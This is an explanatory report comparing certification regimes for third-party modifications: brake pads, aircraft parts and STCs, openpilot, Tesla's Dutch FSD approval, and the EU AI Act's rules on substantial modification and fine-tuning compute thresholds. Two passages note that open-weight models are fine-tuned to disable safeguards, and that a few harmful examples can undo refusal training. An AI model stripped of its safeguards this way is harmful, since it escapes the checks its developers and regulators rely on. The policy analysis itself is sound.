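# Can third-party modifications of safety-critical AI be certified as safe?

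## What it means to certify a modified system

Certification is a formal finding that a defined item meets a stated safety standard in a stated use. Third-party modification is a change to a product by someone other than its manufacturer and outside the manufacturer's control. The question of certifying such changes has long applied to car parts, as when mechanics fit brake pads that the carmaker never saw, and it now applies to software too. Drivers add computers that steer their cars, people with diabetes run insulin-dosing programs that volunteers wrote, and anyone with suitable hardware can retrain an AI model whose developer has published the weights.

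Definitions of certification differ on who may issue a certificate. In *Conformity assessment*, an overview, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO's formal vocabulary, which the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X reproduces in *Attestation*, calls a maker's statement about its own product a declaration. Under American car law, however, manufacturers "certify" their own cars. A wider definition that covers both independent assurance and manufacturers' own statements is more useful for comparing countries, as long as the comparison records who issued each certificate.

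In that wider sense a certificate is a claim with five parts:

1. a defined item;
2. a defined host (the product the item goes into) or a defined use;
3. a test with a pass mark;
4. an accountable holder, meaning the person or company that answers for the item, its production and its faults;
5. control of later changes, backed by reports of faults in use.

### The five parts in a brake pad

A replacement brake pad is a third-party modification that almost nobody worries about, and the European rules for it contain nearly the whole scheme. They stand in UNECE's *Regulation No 90* (2018), which the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe maintains for the countries that apply it. (The rules keep moving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 13 to the 02 series of amendments* (2025) records a further change, adopted in November 2025, that touches the procedure for running in new pads.)

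Approval applies to a type of pad. Two pads belong to the same type only if they share dimensions, function and friction material. The friction material is defined by its specified mixture and processes, so changing either creates a different type of pad. Each pad carries a permanent approval mark and a date or batch number, and it comes in a sealed package that shows whether anyone has opened it.

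An applicant seeking approval for a brake pad specifies the host as a list of vehicle types, and the packaging must name the vehicles, axles and brakes for which the approval holds. One pad may fit dozens of cars, so the tester does not try them all. The test car must be chosen through a worst-case analysis of the whole range, covering at least brake disc size, piston diameter, tyre radius, vehicle mass and top speed.

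To test pads on a passenger car, the tester first runs them in over at least 50 km and 100 brake applications. The car must then pass the ordinary brake tests for its class. Next, the tester compares the new pads with the originals, on a test rig or on the road. In the road version for front pads, the tester disconnects the rear brakes, loads the car fully and brakes from 70 km/h at least six times, pressing harder each time. Over the upper two thirds of the resulting curve, the deceleration with the new pads must be within 15 per cent of that with the originals at the same pedal force. If the originals give 5 metres per second squared, the replacements must give between 4.25 and 5.75, so a pad that brakes much harder than the original also fails. The comparison requires the new pads to perform like a part that an authority has already accepted, so nobody has to decide how good brakes should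 be.

The approval holder is the organisation that can take technical responsibility for the pads and show that it can keep producing the same pads. It must test random samples from production and keep the records. The authority normally inspects once a year and may withdraw the approval if the pads no longer match the approved type.

The regulation requires the holder to notify the authority of every modification. The authority then either accepts that the change is unlikely to do appreciable harm or asks for a new test report, so the holder does not decide alone whether a change matters. The duty to report faults comes from the European Union's general vehicle law, which requires a manufacturer whose part presents a serious risk to give the authorities detailed information about the risk immediately.

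The rules for brake discs require more proof the further a disc departs from the original. A disc identical to the original, from the same production line, needs an audit but no tests. An "equivalent" disc, with the same dimensions and alloy subgroup, must pass tests of high load and repeated heating. An "interchangeable" disc, which fits the same mounting but may differ in design and material, must also pass full braking tests and a comparison with the original. This grading is possible because engineers know beforehand which properties of a disc govern its braking.

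### Approval before sale, self-certification and recall

Regulators differ most in what they require before the first customer fits the part. Under type approval, the European approach to cars, an authority must approve the design first. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) distinguishes a component, which an authority can approve independently of any vehicle, from a "separate technical unit", which it can approve only in relation to one or more specified types of vehicle. An authority can also approve a single vehicle, whether or not it is unique. The regulation defines the manufacturer as whoever takes responsibility for the approval and for production, even if they did not take part in every stage of design and construction, so a company can answer for something that others partly built.

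The United States relies on self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, does not approve vehicles or equipment. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the manufacturer uses "reasonable care" to certify that its product meets every applicable federal standard. By law, those standards must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA tests some products after they are certified.

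Manufacturers self-certify only the equipment that a federal standard covers. Makers of brake hoses and brake fluid must certify their products under such standards, but no federal standard covers brake pads. In a 2005 letter to the parts supplier ACDelco, NHTSA's chief counsel explained that the standards regulate vehicles' brake systems as a whole, so pad makers have nothing to certify. In 2008 NHTSA gave much the same answer to a federation of European brake-lining makers, who had asked about pads with Regulation No 90 approval. The handbook's list of regulated equipment, revised in May 2026, still does not include pads.

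The American pad is subject to action only after sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its product must notify NHTSA within five working days, tell owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall on its own finding. These rules cover far more than replacement parts, because the statute's definition of "motor vehicle equipment" includes anything sold to improve a vehicle's systems or as "an accessory or addition" to the vehicle. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation of the add-on driving system openpilot in September 2026, after five crashes. However, NHTSA routinely receives little information about faults, because the early-warning rules require most makers of replacement equipment to report only claims and notices about incidents involving a death.

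A product can be sold lawfully without being certified. The same brake pad can have all five parts of a certificate in Munich but only some of them in Chicago, because US federal law holds the maker accountable and requires it to deal with defects, but doesn't require a test before sale or a list of approved cars. Individual states may add requirements. This difference doesn't show which city has better brakes, since that would require failure rates from both.

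### Four kinds of modification

A replacement brake pad is a passive part that nearly copies the original. Changes to computer-controlled systems take other forms, and they make different parts of the certificate harder to support.

Some modifications add a device that sends its own commands to the car. The main example is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai, which also sells the device it runs on. According to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article from the Chinese car-industry outlet 汽车商业评论, the device costs $999, mounts on the windscreen and plugs into the car's electronic control network through a wiring harness. The software analyses camera images of the road, reads the car's speed, steering and cruise-control state, then controls steering, acceleration and braking through the car's original controllers. This is Level 2 driver assistance, meaning the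 system controls steering and speed together while the driver must supervise at all times.

In some cars openpilot controls both direction and speed, while in others it only keeps the car in its lane and the factory cruise control handles following distance and braking. The same device and software therefore form a different driving system in each model of car. This makes certification difficult, because the results of a test in one model cannot simply be assumed to apply to the others. The worst-case method for brake pads might help, but someone would first have to work out which properties of a car make it the worst case for a steering computer.

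One way to modify a system is to change its source code, the text of a program as programmers write it. When the code is open, anyone may copy it and maintain an altered version, called a fork. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, names FrogPilot as a fork of openpilot, which comma.ai publishes. A fork can run on the same device in the same car as the original, so the two can look identical from outside. Reviewers can compare the two versions to see which lines differ, but working out how those lines affect a moving car is harder.

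**Altered model weights.** A trained AI model consists largely of a file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release such files, explains that weights hold what the model has learned and determine how much each feature of an input counts towards its output. To train a model, a program runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, usually with far less data, for instance to make a general model better at medical questions. The developer of an open-weight model has published the file, so anyone can download, run and fine-tune it, though the training data may well stay private.

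Comparing two versions of such a file yields a long list of small numerical differences, and nobody can reliably tell from them how the model's behaviour will change. The model also uses the same weights for many tasks, so training meant to change one behaviour can change others. Fine-tuning is only one way to modify a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists pruning (removing some of the weights), quantization (storing them less precisely) and merging (combining several models), among others, and concludes that a developer has to assess "a distribution of possible downstream model variants" instead of one deployed system.

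One particular fine-tuned copy of a model is easy to define, because a checksum, a short code that a computer derives from the file, will expose any later change. But nobody can define in advance the whole family of copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes models that pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, with no central monitoring. It is then unclear what a certificate would cover, who would hold it, and who would control later changes. A company that fine-tunes one model for one purpose, and puts its name to the result, is in a much better position than the original developer trying to answer for everyone's modifications.

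The last category is **devices that disable a safeguard**. Some cars check for an attentive driver by sensing force on the steering wheel, and a weight on the rim can imitate a hand. Such a product may be simple, well made and consistent from unit to unit, but it has no sensible pass mark because it works by making another safety measure fail. Software can have the same effect. A fork could stop using the camera that watches the driver, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This category is defined by purpose, so it can overlap with any of the other three.

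### "Safe enough", and the evidence for it

In certification, "safe" generally means safe enough by a stated standard in a stated use. Approval of replacement brake pads under Regulation No 90, for example, means that a car of a given type brakes about as well with them as it did before. Nobody can certify that the pads will never fail. Under ISO's vocabulary, a statement of conformity is likewise not by itself a legal guarantee.

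What a safety certificate covers can depend heavily on the system's stated use. IT之家 reports that comma.ai warns that drivers must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing a pedal or the cancel button. A finding that a Level 2 system is safe would therefore apply to the system together with an alert driver, not to the same car with the driver asleep. General-purpose AI models are harder to certify because their developers release them for almost any use, while a pass mark has to be set for a particular one.

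Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a modified system meets its standard, and none can replace another. Rules show what an authority requires but do not prove that parts on the road comply. A test shows what a system does under set conditions. For example, the 15 per cent comparison for brake pads starts each stop with cool brakes on a level road. Enforcement cases show how regulators act, which depends on their powers and priorities as well as on the danger. Only field data show what happens at scale, with ordinary owners and badly fitted parts, but causes can be hard to identify. 汽车商业评论 points out that in the openpilot crashes, a device that was switched on was not necessarily controlling the car.

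## How modified aircraft, engines and car parts are approved

American aviation law has had a procedure for third-party changes to aircraft since at least 1964. The law treats making a part for an existing design differently from changing the design.

### Replacement parts for aircraft

In the United States, a person or company must have a Parts Manufacturer Approval (PMA) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before making replacement or modification parts to sell for use on aircraft, engines or propellers of approved design. The FAA's *Parts Manufacturer Approval (PMA)* lists exceptions only for parts that nobody sells separately. An owner may make a part for their own aircraft, an airline for its own fleet, and a repair station for an aircraft it has in for repair. Owners and airlines must still follow federal maintenance rules when they install these parts, and anyone who wants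 to sell them to others needs a PMA.

A maker can qualify in two ways. The first is to show that its part is identical, "the same in all respects", to a part on an approved product, which lets the maker rely on the FAA's earlier judgement of the original. A licence from the original designer is enough to show that the parts are identical. According to slides from the FAA's *2019 PMA 101 Workshop* (2019), the licensor then remains responsible for the design and for approving minor changes to it. The second way is "test and computation", in which the maker must prove from scratch that its own design meets the airworthiness requirements for the product that the part goes into.

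A company that wants to sell a fuel pump of its own design for a piston engine must name the engine and file drawings, specifications of materials and processes, and test reports. The FAA's *Part Manufacturer Approval Procedures* (2023) also requires a safety assessment, which traces the effects of a pump failure on the assembly the pump belongs to and then on the whole engine or aircraft. The company must confirm that the existing maintenance instructions still apply or draft new ones. It also needs a quality system for its factory and a plan for keeping the part safe in service.

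The FAA decides how closely to involve itself by considering the applicant's safety culture, stability, suppliers and past dealings with the agency, along with the importance of the part and the novelty of its manufacturing. For critical parts, or parts with a fixed service life, the FAA and the applicant may agree on a detailed plan of tests and inspections beforehand. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the applicant may not alter the part between showing that it complies and presenting it for inspection or test, so the FAA examines the same design that the paperwork describes.

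A PMA covers both design and production, and it applies only to particular makes and models. Mechanics can look up a part in a public FAA database by its maker, its number or the aircraft it fits. The holder of a PMA must keep its quality system running, make sure every part conforms to the approved design, and investigate and report problems in service. It also needs the FAA's approval before introducing a major design change, and it can't transfer the PMA to another company.

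### Changes to an aircraft's design

A new engine or autopilot can alter the behaviour of the whole aircraft, so checking the new component alone would not be enough. The FAA uses the Supplemental Type Certificate (STC) to approve such modifications when they involve a "major change in type design". Federal rules define a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or other properties that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major.

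Under the regulation in eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, a company that holds an aircraft's original type certificate may either amend it or apply for a supplemental type certificate (STC) when it changes the design. Anyone else must apply for an STC. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole design again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

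An STC project starts with an application and preliminary meetings. The FAA then draws up a certification programme and agrees with the applicant on which requirements the altered aircraft must meet. The applicant must show that the altered product meets them, including the limits on noise, exhaust emissions or fuel efficiency if the change affects those. The resulting certificate legally consists of the original type certificate and the approval of the change. According to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, it approves "not only the modification but also how that modification affects the original design".

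An STC applies to a modification in combination with a particular aircraft model. This addresses the difficulty with an add-on driving computer, which forms a different system in each model of car. Retrofit autopilots show that the approach can work for equipment that takes over the controls. Garmin sells one, the GFC 500, for light aircraft that other companies built, under STCs that list the eligible models. The aircraft's maker may have had no part in the project. But the certificate holder must extend the evidence to each model before adding it to the list, and pilots train for a licence in a way that buyers of an add-on driving computer do not.

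One company can hold the STC while hundreds of workshops carry out the modification. The holder must give written permission, in a form acceptable to the FAA, to each person who uses the certificate. An STC can also be the basis for a PMA, which allows its holder to make and sell the necessary parts. Both STC holders and PMA holders must report serious failures to the FAA.

### California's exemption for engine parts

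California requires a much narrower finding for modified car engines. Section 27156 of its Vehicle Code prohibits people from advertising, selling or installing aftermarket parts that could interfere with emission controls, unless the state has exempted them. *Manufacturers of Aftermarket Parts*, from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), explains that the board exempts a part through a numbered Executive Order if it determines that the part does not increase the vehicle's emissions.

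The maker submits test data and fills in one of twelve forms, depending on the kind of product. As with brake pads, one part may fit dozens of cars, and the solution is similar. CARB groups vehicles of similar design into engine families, and SEMA, the American aftermarket trade association, describes testing on a "worst-case vehicle configuration", with further tests if the part fits many different vehicles. The draft of CARB's current procedures provided that a part that meets the criteria "shall be issued" an order, so under that wording the agency could not refuse a compliant part because it objected to engine tuning.

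The order covers specific vehicles, and inspectors at the state's emissions-test stations can check its number long after the part was sold, even if the car has a new owner. If a part is deficient, the state can order the maker to stop selling it, demand a plan of correction or declare the part non-compliant, under California Code of Regulations' *Section 2225*.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency doesn't ask for test data in advance. According to SEMA, the agency relies on the maker's own certification but expects the maker to have adequate data if anyone questions the part later. Many makers therefore treat the Californian order as the most direct way to show compliance in all fifty states.

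An Executive Order is easy to grant and check largely because it covers so little. A supercharger kit can have one even if nobody has examined whether the car's brakes are adequate for its new power. The public could easily mistake it for a general approval, as with any certificate that covers less than overall safety.

### When a modification voids a car's permit

German rules start with the car rather than the part. Under section 19 of the country's vehicle licensing regulation, the StVZO, a car's operating permit lapses if someone makes a change that alters the approved type of vehicle, is likely to endanger road users, or worsens exhaust emissions or noise. The owner may then no longer drive the car on public roads as before, even if the shop sold the part legally.

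The permit remains valid if the part has its own approval covering that car and the owner meets any conditions. European and United Nations approvals can both count, so fitting a brake pad approved under UN Regulation No 90 does not invalidate the permit. Some approvals require an inspector to check the installation, because even a sound wheel can rub against the bodywork if it is fitted badly. If the part has no approval, an officially recognised expert can examine the individual car, and the authority may issue a new permit based on the expert's report. German tuners use this procedure for one-off conversions. The result does not automatically apply to any other car.

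Articles 55 and 56 of the European Union's general vehicle regulation, 2018/858, cover parts that have not been approved under another rule and may pose a serious risk to systems essential for a vehicle's safety or environmental performance. They apply only to parts on a list that the European Commission has the power to fill and amend, so a risky new device can fall outside the scheme because it isn't listed. A maker may not sell a listed part until an approval authority has authorised it, based on a test report from a designated technical service. The maker must then keep production consistent and tell the authority about changes that affect the authorisation, and the authority decides whether new tests are necessary.

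### What UN Regulation 171 demands of a driving system

UN Regulation 171, from 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", its name for Level 2 systems such as openpilot. It relies on a mixture of evidence because driver-assistance software has no equivalent of a brake pad's curve of deceleration against pedal force.

Much of the regulation concerns the driver. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and bring the car to a stop if the driver still doesn't respond. The driver must be able to override it at any time. The manufacturer must guard against drivers relying on the system too much, and may not mislead customers about what it can do. The authority assesses the driving itself by auditing the manufacturer's safety analysis, then testing the vehicle on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious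 incidents and, at least once a year, the system's performance.

The most prominent test of these rules so far is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026 after examining it for more than a year and a half. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. A driver who persistently fails to pay attention temporarily loses access to the system.

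Regulation 171 did not cover everything Tesla wanted to offer, so the company used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 for the rest. EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) Set for Netherlands Approval on April 10* (2026) explains that this article allows exemptions for technologies that existing rules do not yet cover. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the ordinary rules would ensure. Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-free motorway driving.

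Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's documents addressed more than 400 requirements and that the testing programme included over 4,500 scenarios on test tracks. In June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* added that the authority itself had carried out more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. It compared test vehicles that had FSD Supervised with recent Teslas that did not, which avoids comparing new cars with old ones. However, the test vehicles probably had unusually attentive drivers, which could make the system look safer than it is.

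RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 equipped cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". This is reassuring about frequent, obvious failures but shows little about fatal ones. There are roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres on Dutch roads, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would produce about 0.12 deaths. Even a system several times as deadly as ordinary driving could easily have caused no deaths in those first months.

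RDW has also changed how it describes its conclusion. It first called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in its June explanation it called the system "at least as safe as" them. Both times it gave the strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. The later wording sets a lower standard, which is closer to what Article 39 requires.

The software could still change after the approval. In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a lower cap on how far above the speed limit drivers could set the car to go. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the maximum fell from 150 to 110 km/h (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The system was also renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, after years of complaints that the old name misled drivers.

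The approval is still provisional and applies only in the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries that have chosen to recognise it. EU member states are due to vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65 per cent of the population, and that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. France, an early critic, now intends to vote in favour.

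### The secret safety review

The Dutch authority, RDW, has published the amount of testing but not the results. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that RDW would not explain how it measured performance or why it concluded that the system was safe. RDW told them that disclosure would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails that the two Reuters reporters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. RDW maintains that the decision was its own, according to a Chinese news portal's account of the Reuters findings (凤凰网, *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密*, 2026). Six other European regulators, including Germany's, also declined to release test data.

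One reason to look more closely was Reuters' finding that Tesla had given European regulators inflated American safety figures. According to 凤凰网, Tesla compared the rate of crashes serious enough to set off airbags in cars using FSD with a federal crash rate that included minor accidents. It also compared its own cars with an American fleet whose average age was over 12 years. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied being misled and said it hadn't relied on those statistics. RDW did use Tesla's European data, after checking how the company had collected and analysed them. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reported that Tesla had also pushed RDW to scale back its review and had balked at a €365,000 bill.

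Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argued that RDW should publish its test process and analysis in the public interest. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected that without this information the public has to trust that RDW did the necessary work. ETSC had sent RDW questions within a week of the approval, in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

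RDW's defence is partly convincing. Manufacturers share sensitive material with approval authorities, and would presumably share less if it became public. Authorities don't normally publish the full file on a brake pad either, but anyone can read the pass mark in Regulation No 90 and repeat the comparison with a test car. In the Tesla case, the crucial judgement is that the system is at least as safe as the alternative, but outsiders don't know how safety was measured or how large the margin was.

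Although details have been kept from the public, there has been some outside review. RDW gave information to other member states, and France decided to run its own tests. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened driver monitoring and cut the speed margin that RDW had accepted in April. This does not show that the original approval was unsafe, but the other regulators did find things worth changing.

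### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Item | Host | Test and pass mark | Holder | Later changes and faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Parts Manufacturer Approval | A part, with its drawings, materials and processes | Listed makes and models | Identical to an approved part, or meets airworthiness rules by test and computation | The part's maker | FAA approves major changes; holder reports failures |
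| US Supplemental Type Certificate | A major design change | The aircraft, engine or propeller as altered | The altered product meets the applicable rules | The applicant, who permits others to use it | New major changes need approval; holder reports failures |
| California Executive Order | An add-on or modified part | Specific vehicles | No increase in emissions | The part's maker | State can stop sales or require a correction plan |
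| German operating permit | A modification to a car | The individual car | Part approval covers it, or an inspector accepts it | Part's maker or car's owner | A further risky change can void the permit |
| EU authorisation of risky parts | A listed part | Vehicles whose essential systems it could harm | Requirements set for that part | The part's maker | Maker notifies; authority decides on new tests |
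| UN Regulation No 90 | A type of brake pad | Listed vehicles | Performs within 15 per cent of the original | Approval holder | Maker notifies authority of every change |
| UN Regulation 171 | A driver-assistance system | A type of vehicle | Safety audit, track and road tests | Vehicle manufacturer | Changes return to authority; incident and performance reports |

### Can another company's driving system win approval?

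Regulation 171, in the last row of the table, is the obstacle for a product like openpilot. The vehicle's manufacturer applies for approval, and an authority approves a type of vehicle with regard to its driver-assistance system. The regulation offers no separate approval for a device that another company sells for those cars.

Other parts of EU law could in principle allow approval. The general vehicle regulation's category of "separate technical unit" would suit an add-on computer well, and Article 39 allows applications for separate technical units with new technology. A company can also become the manufacturer of a later stage of a vehicle, as firms do when they turn vans into ambulances. A German owner could ask an expert to examine one modified car. However, there is no sign that anyone has used any of these procedures for an add-on system that steers the car.

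Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority has approved simpler third-party electronics, issuing part permits for retrofit systems that alert lorry drivers to cyclists beside them before a turn. These systems only warn the driver, so a fault doesn't change how the lorry drives. An add-on that sends steering commands can create a hazard that the original car did not have, and the applicant would need to show how the device interacts with each car's own controllers.

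Approval also takes time and money. Tesla needed eighteen months even though it controlled the car, the software and the data. The disputed €365,000 bill alone would buy several hundred openpilot devices. An outside company would have to obtain comparable evidence for every type of car it wanted to support, perhaps without the carmaker's cooperation. American self-certification doesn't require companies to submit such evidence to a regulator before sale.

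### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation's treatment of machine learning is relevant because aviation already has a working procedure for outsiders' modifications. Developers of conventional aircraft software trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. They cannot do this for individual weights in a trained model, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

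The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" as a substitute. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks the developer to define the model's operating conditions, show that the training data represent those conditions, document the training, and verify performance on data the model has not seen. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 and invited comments from industry. The proposal was a step towards rules that applicants could use, and it started with systems that learn from data and assist or work alongside people.

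The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. Regulators can examine a fixed version much as they examine any other design, but a system that keeps learning may no longer match the evidence by the time anyone relies on it. EASA's concept paper also focuses on models that finish training before approval. Under either approach, retraining a certified model would be a design change, and a third party making a major change would presumably have to apply for a Supplemental Type Certificate.

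## Who answers in law for an AI system that someone else has changed

Under aviation law, anyone who wants to make a major change to an aircraft has to apply for a certificate covering the change. Most other product law offers modifiers no such certificate and instead sets a threshold for changes. The original manufacturer still answers for the product if a change falls below the threshold, and the modifier has few duties. If a change goes above it, the law treats the result as a new product and the modifier as its manufacturer, who has to show that it is safe. Laws differ on where the threshold is and what it measures.

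### When a modified AI system counts as a new one

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "providers" of high-risk AI systems. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component in one, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which means checking it against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

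Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

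*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the vendor anticipated none of these changes in its assessment, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

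The retailer would then become the provider. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, transfers the provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. It also transfers them to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or that makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. The last rule is hardly needed to cover a company that builds a recruitment tool around downloaded weights, because that company developed the tool and is already its provider.

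A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, even if the modifier never passes the system on. However, the European Commission's *Article 43* provides that for most of the listed purposes, including recruitment, the provider performs this assessment itself, so the retailer would be judging its own modification. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, lets a modifier skip new tests for aspects that the change does not affect.

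Many everyday changes are harder to classify. Schnurr asks what would happen if the same retailer only retrained the model each year on recent applications, which might shift its accuracy for some groups, or only lowered the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Either change could alter the risk without adding a function. It is also unclear whether a company becomes a provider when its HR staff use a general chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

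Whether customers who change a system become providers themselves depends largely on what the first provider assessed and documented. Customers have more room to make changes if the provider assessed a wide range of settings and uses. A narrower assessment takes the provider less work at the start but leaves more for customers to do. Similarly, under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them.

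This approach judges one system at a time, so it can miss dangers that arise from how systems interact. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's system to estimate surgical risk. Two other systems use its scores, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to set alarm thresholds after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy improves. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two systems may be receiving inputs outside the range on which their makers validated them. The alarms may therefore work less well, even though nobody has made a substantial modification.

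### What the first provider still owes

Once the duties pass to a modifier, the original provider is no longer the provider of the modified system, but it must still help the modifier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

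The duty to cooperate and hand over documents does not apply to a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The modifier would then have all of a provider's duties but little of the evidence needed to fulfil them, such as information about the training data.

A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose AI models. It isn't obvious how a developer whose weights anyone can download would sign such an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on them.

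None of this applies directly to openpilot or to aircraft. The AI Act leaves cars and aviation to their own safety laws, which are supposed to take its requirements into account later. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. Medical devices remain under the Act.

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally stays outside the rules unless its design later changes significantly, so a modification can bring an old system under the Act.

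Guidance is also late. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to Schnurr. It had published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) describes their interpretation of the test for regulated products as broad. Technical standards would give a modifier specific requirements to test against, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

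### One third of the original compute

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, has applied since August 2025. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes, the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes such a model. The European Commission answered that question in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

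In principle, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Take a model with 8 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about the size of Meta's Llama 3 8B from 2024. The original training used about

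6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Since the number of weights stays the same when someone fine-tunes the whole model, it cancels out, and the test comes down to the ratio of new data to old. The modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens.

| Modification of the 8-billion-weight model | New tokens | Operations | Share of original compute |
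|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00007% |
| Large specialist fine-tune | 1 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.007% |
| Commission's threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33% |

The small fine-tune would need 500,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10²³ for any other model. Even the lower of these is nearly 70,000 times the compute used for the small fine-tune.

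A model's safety depends on what its training taught it, which the amount of compute does not measure. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ten harmful examples could undo much of a commercial chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests. Merging two models, or deleting some of a model's weights, can involve no further training. A modifier could therefore remove a model's safeguards and stay far below the compute threshold, while a company that spent months teaching the model Finnish law might come closer to the threshold without making the model any more dangerous.

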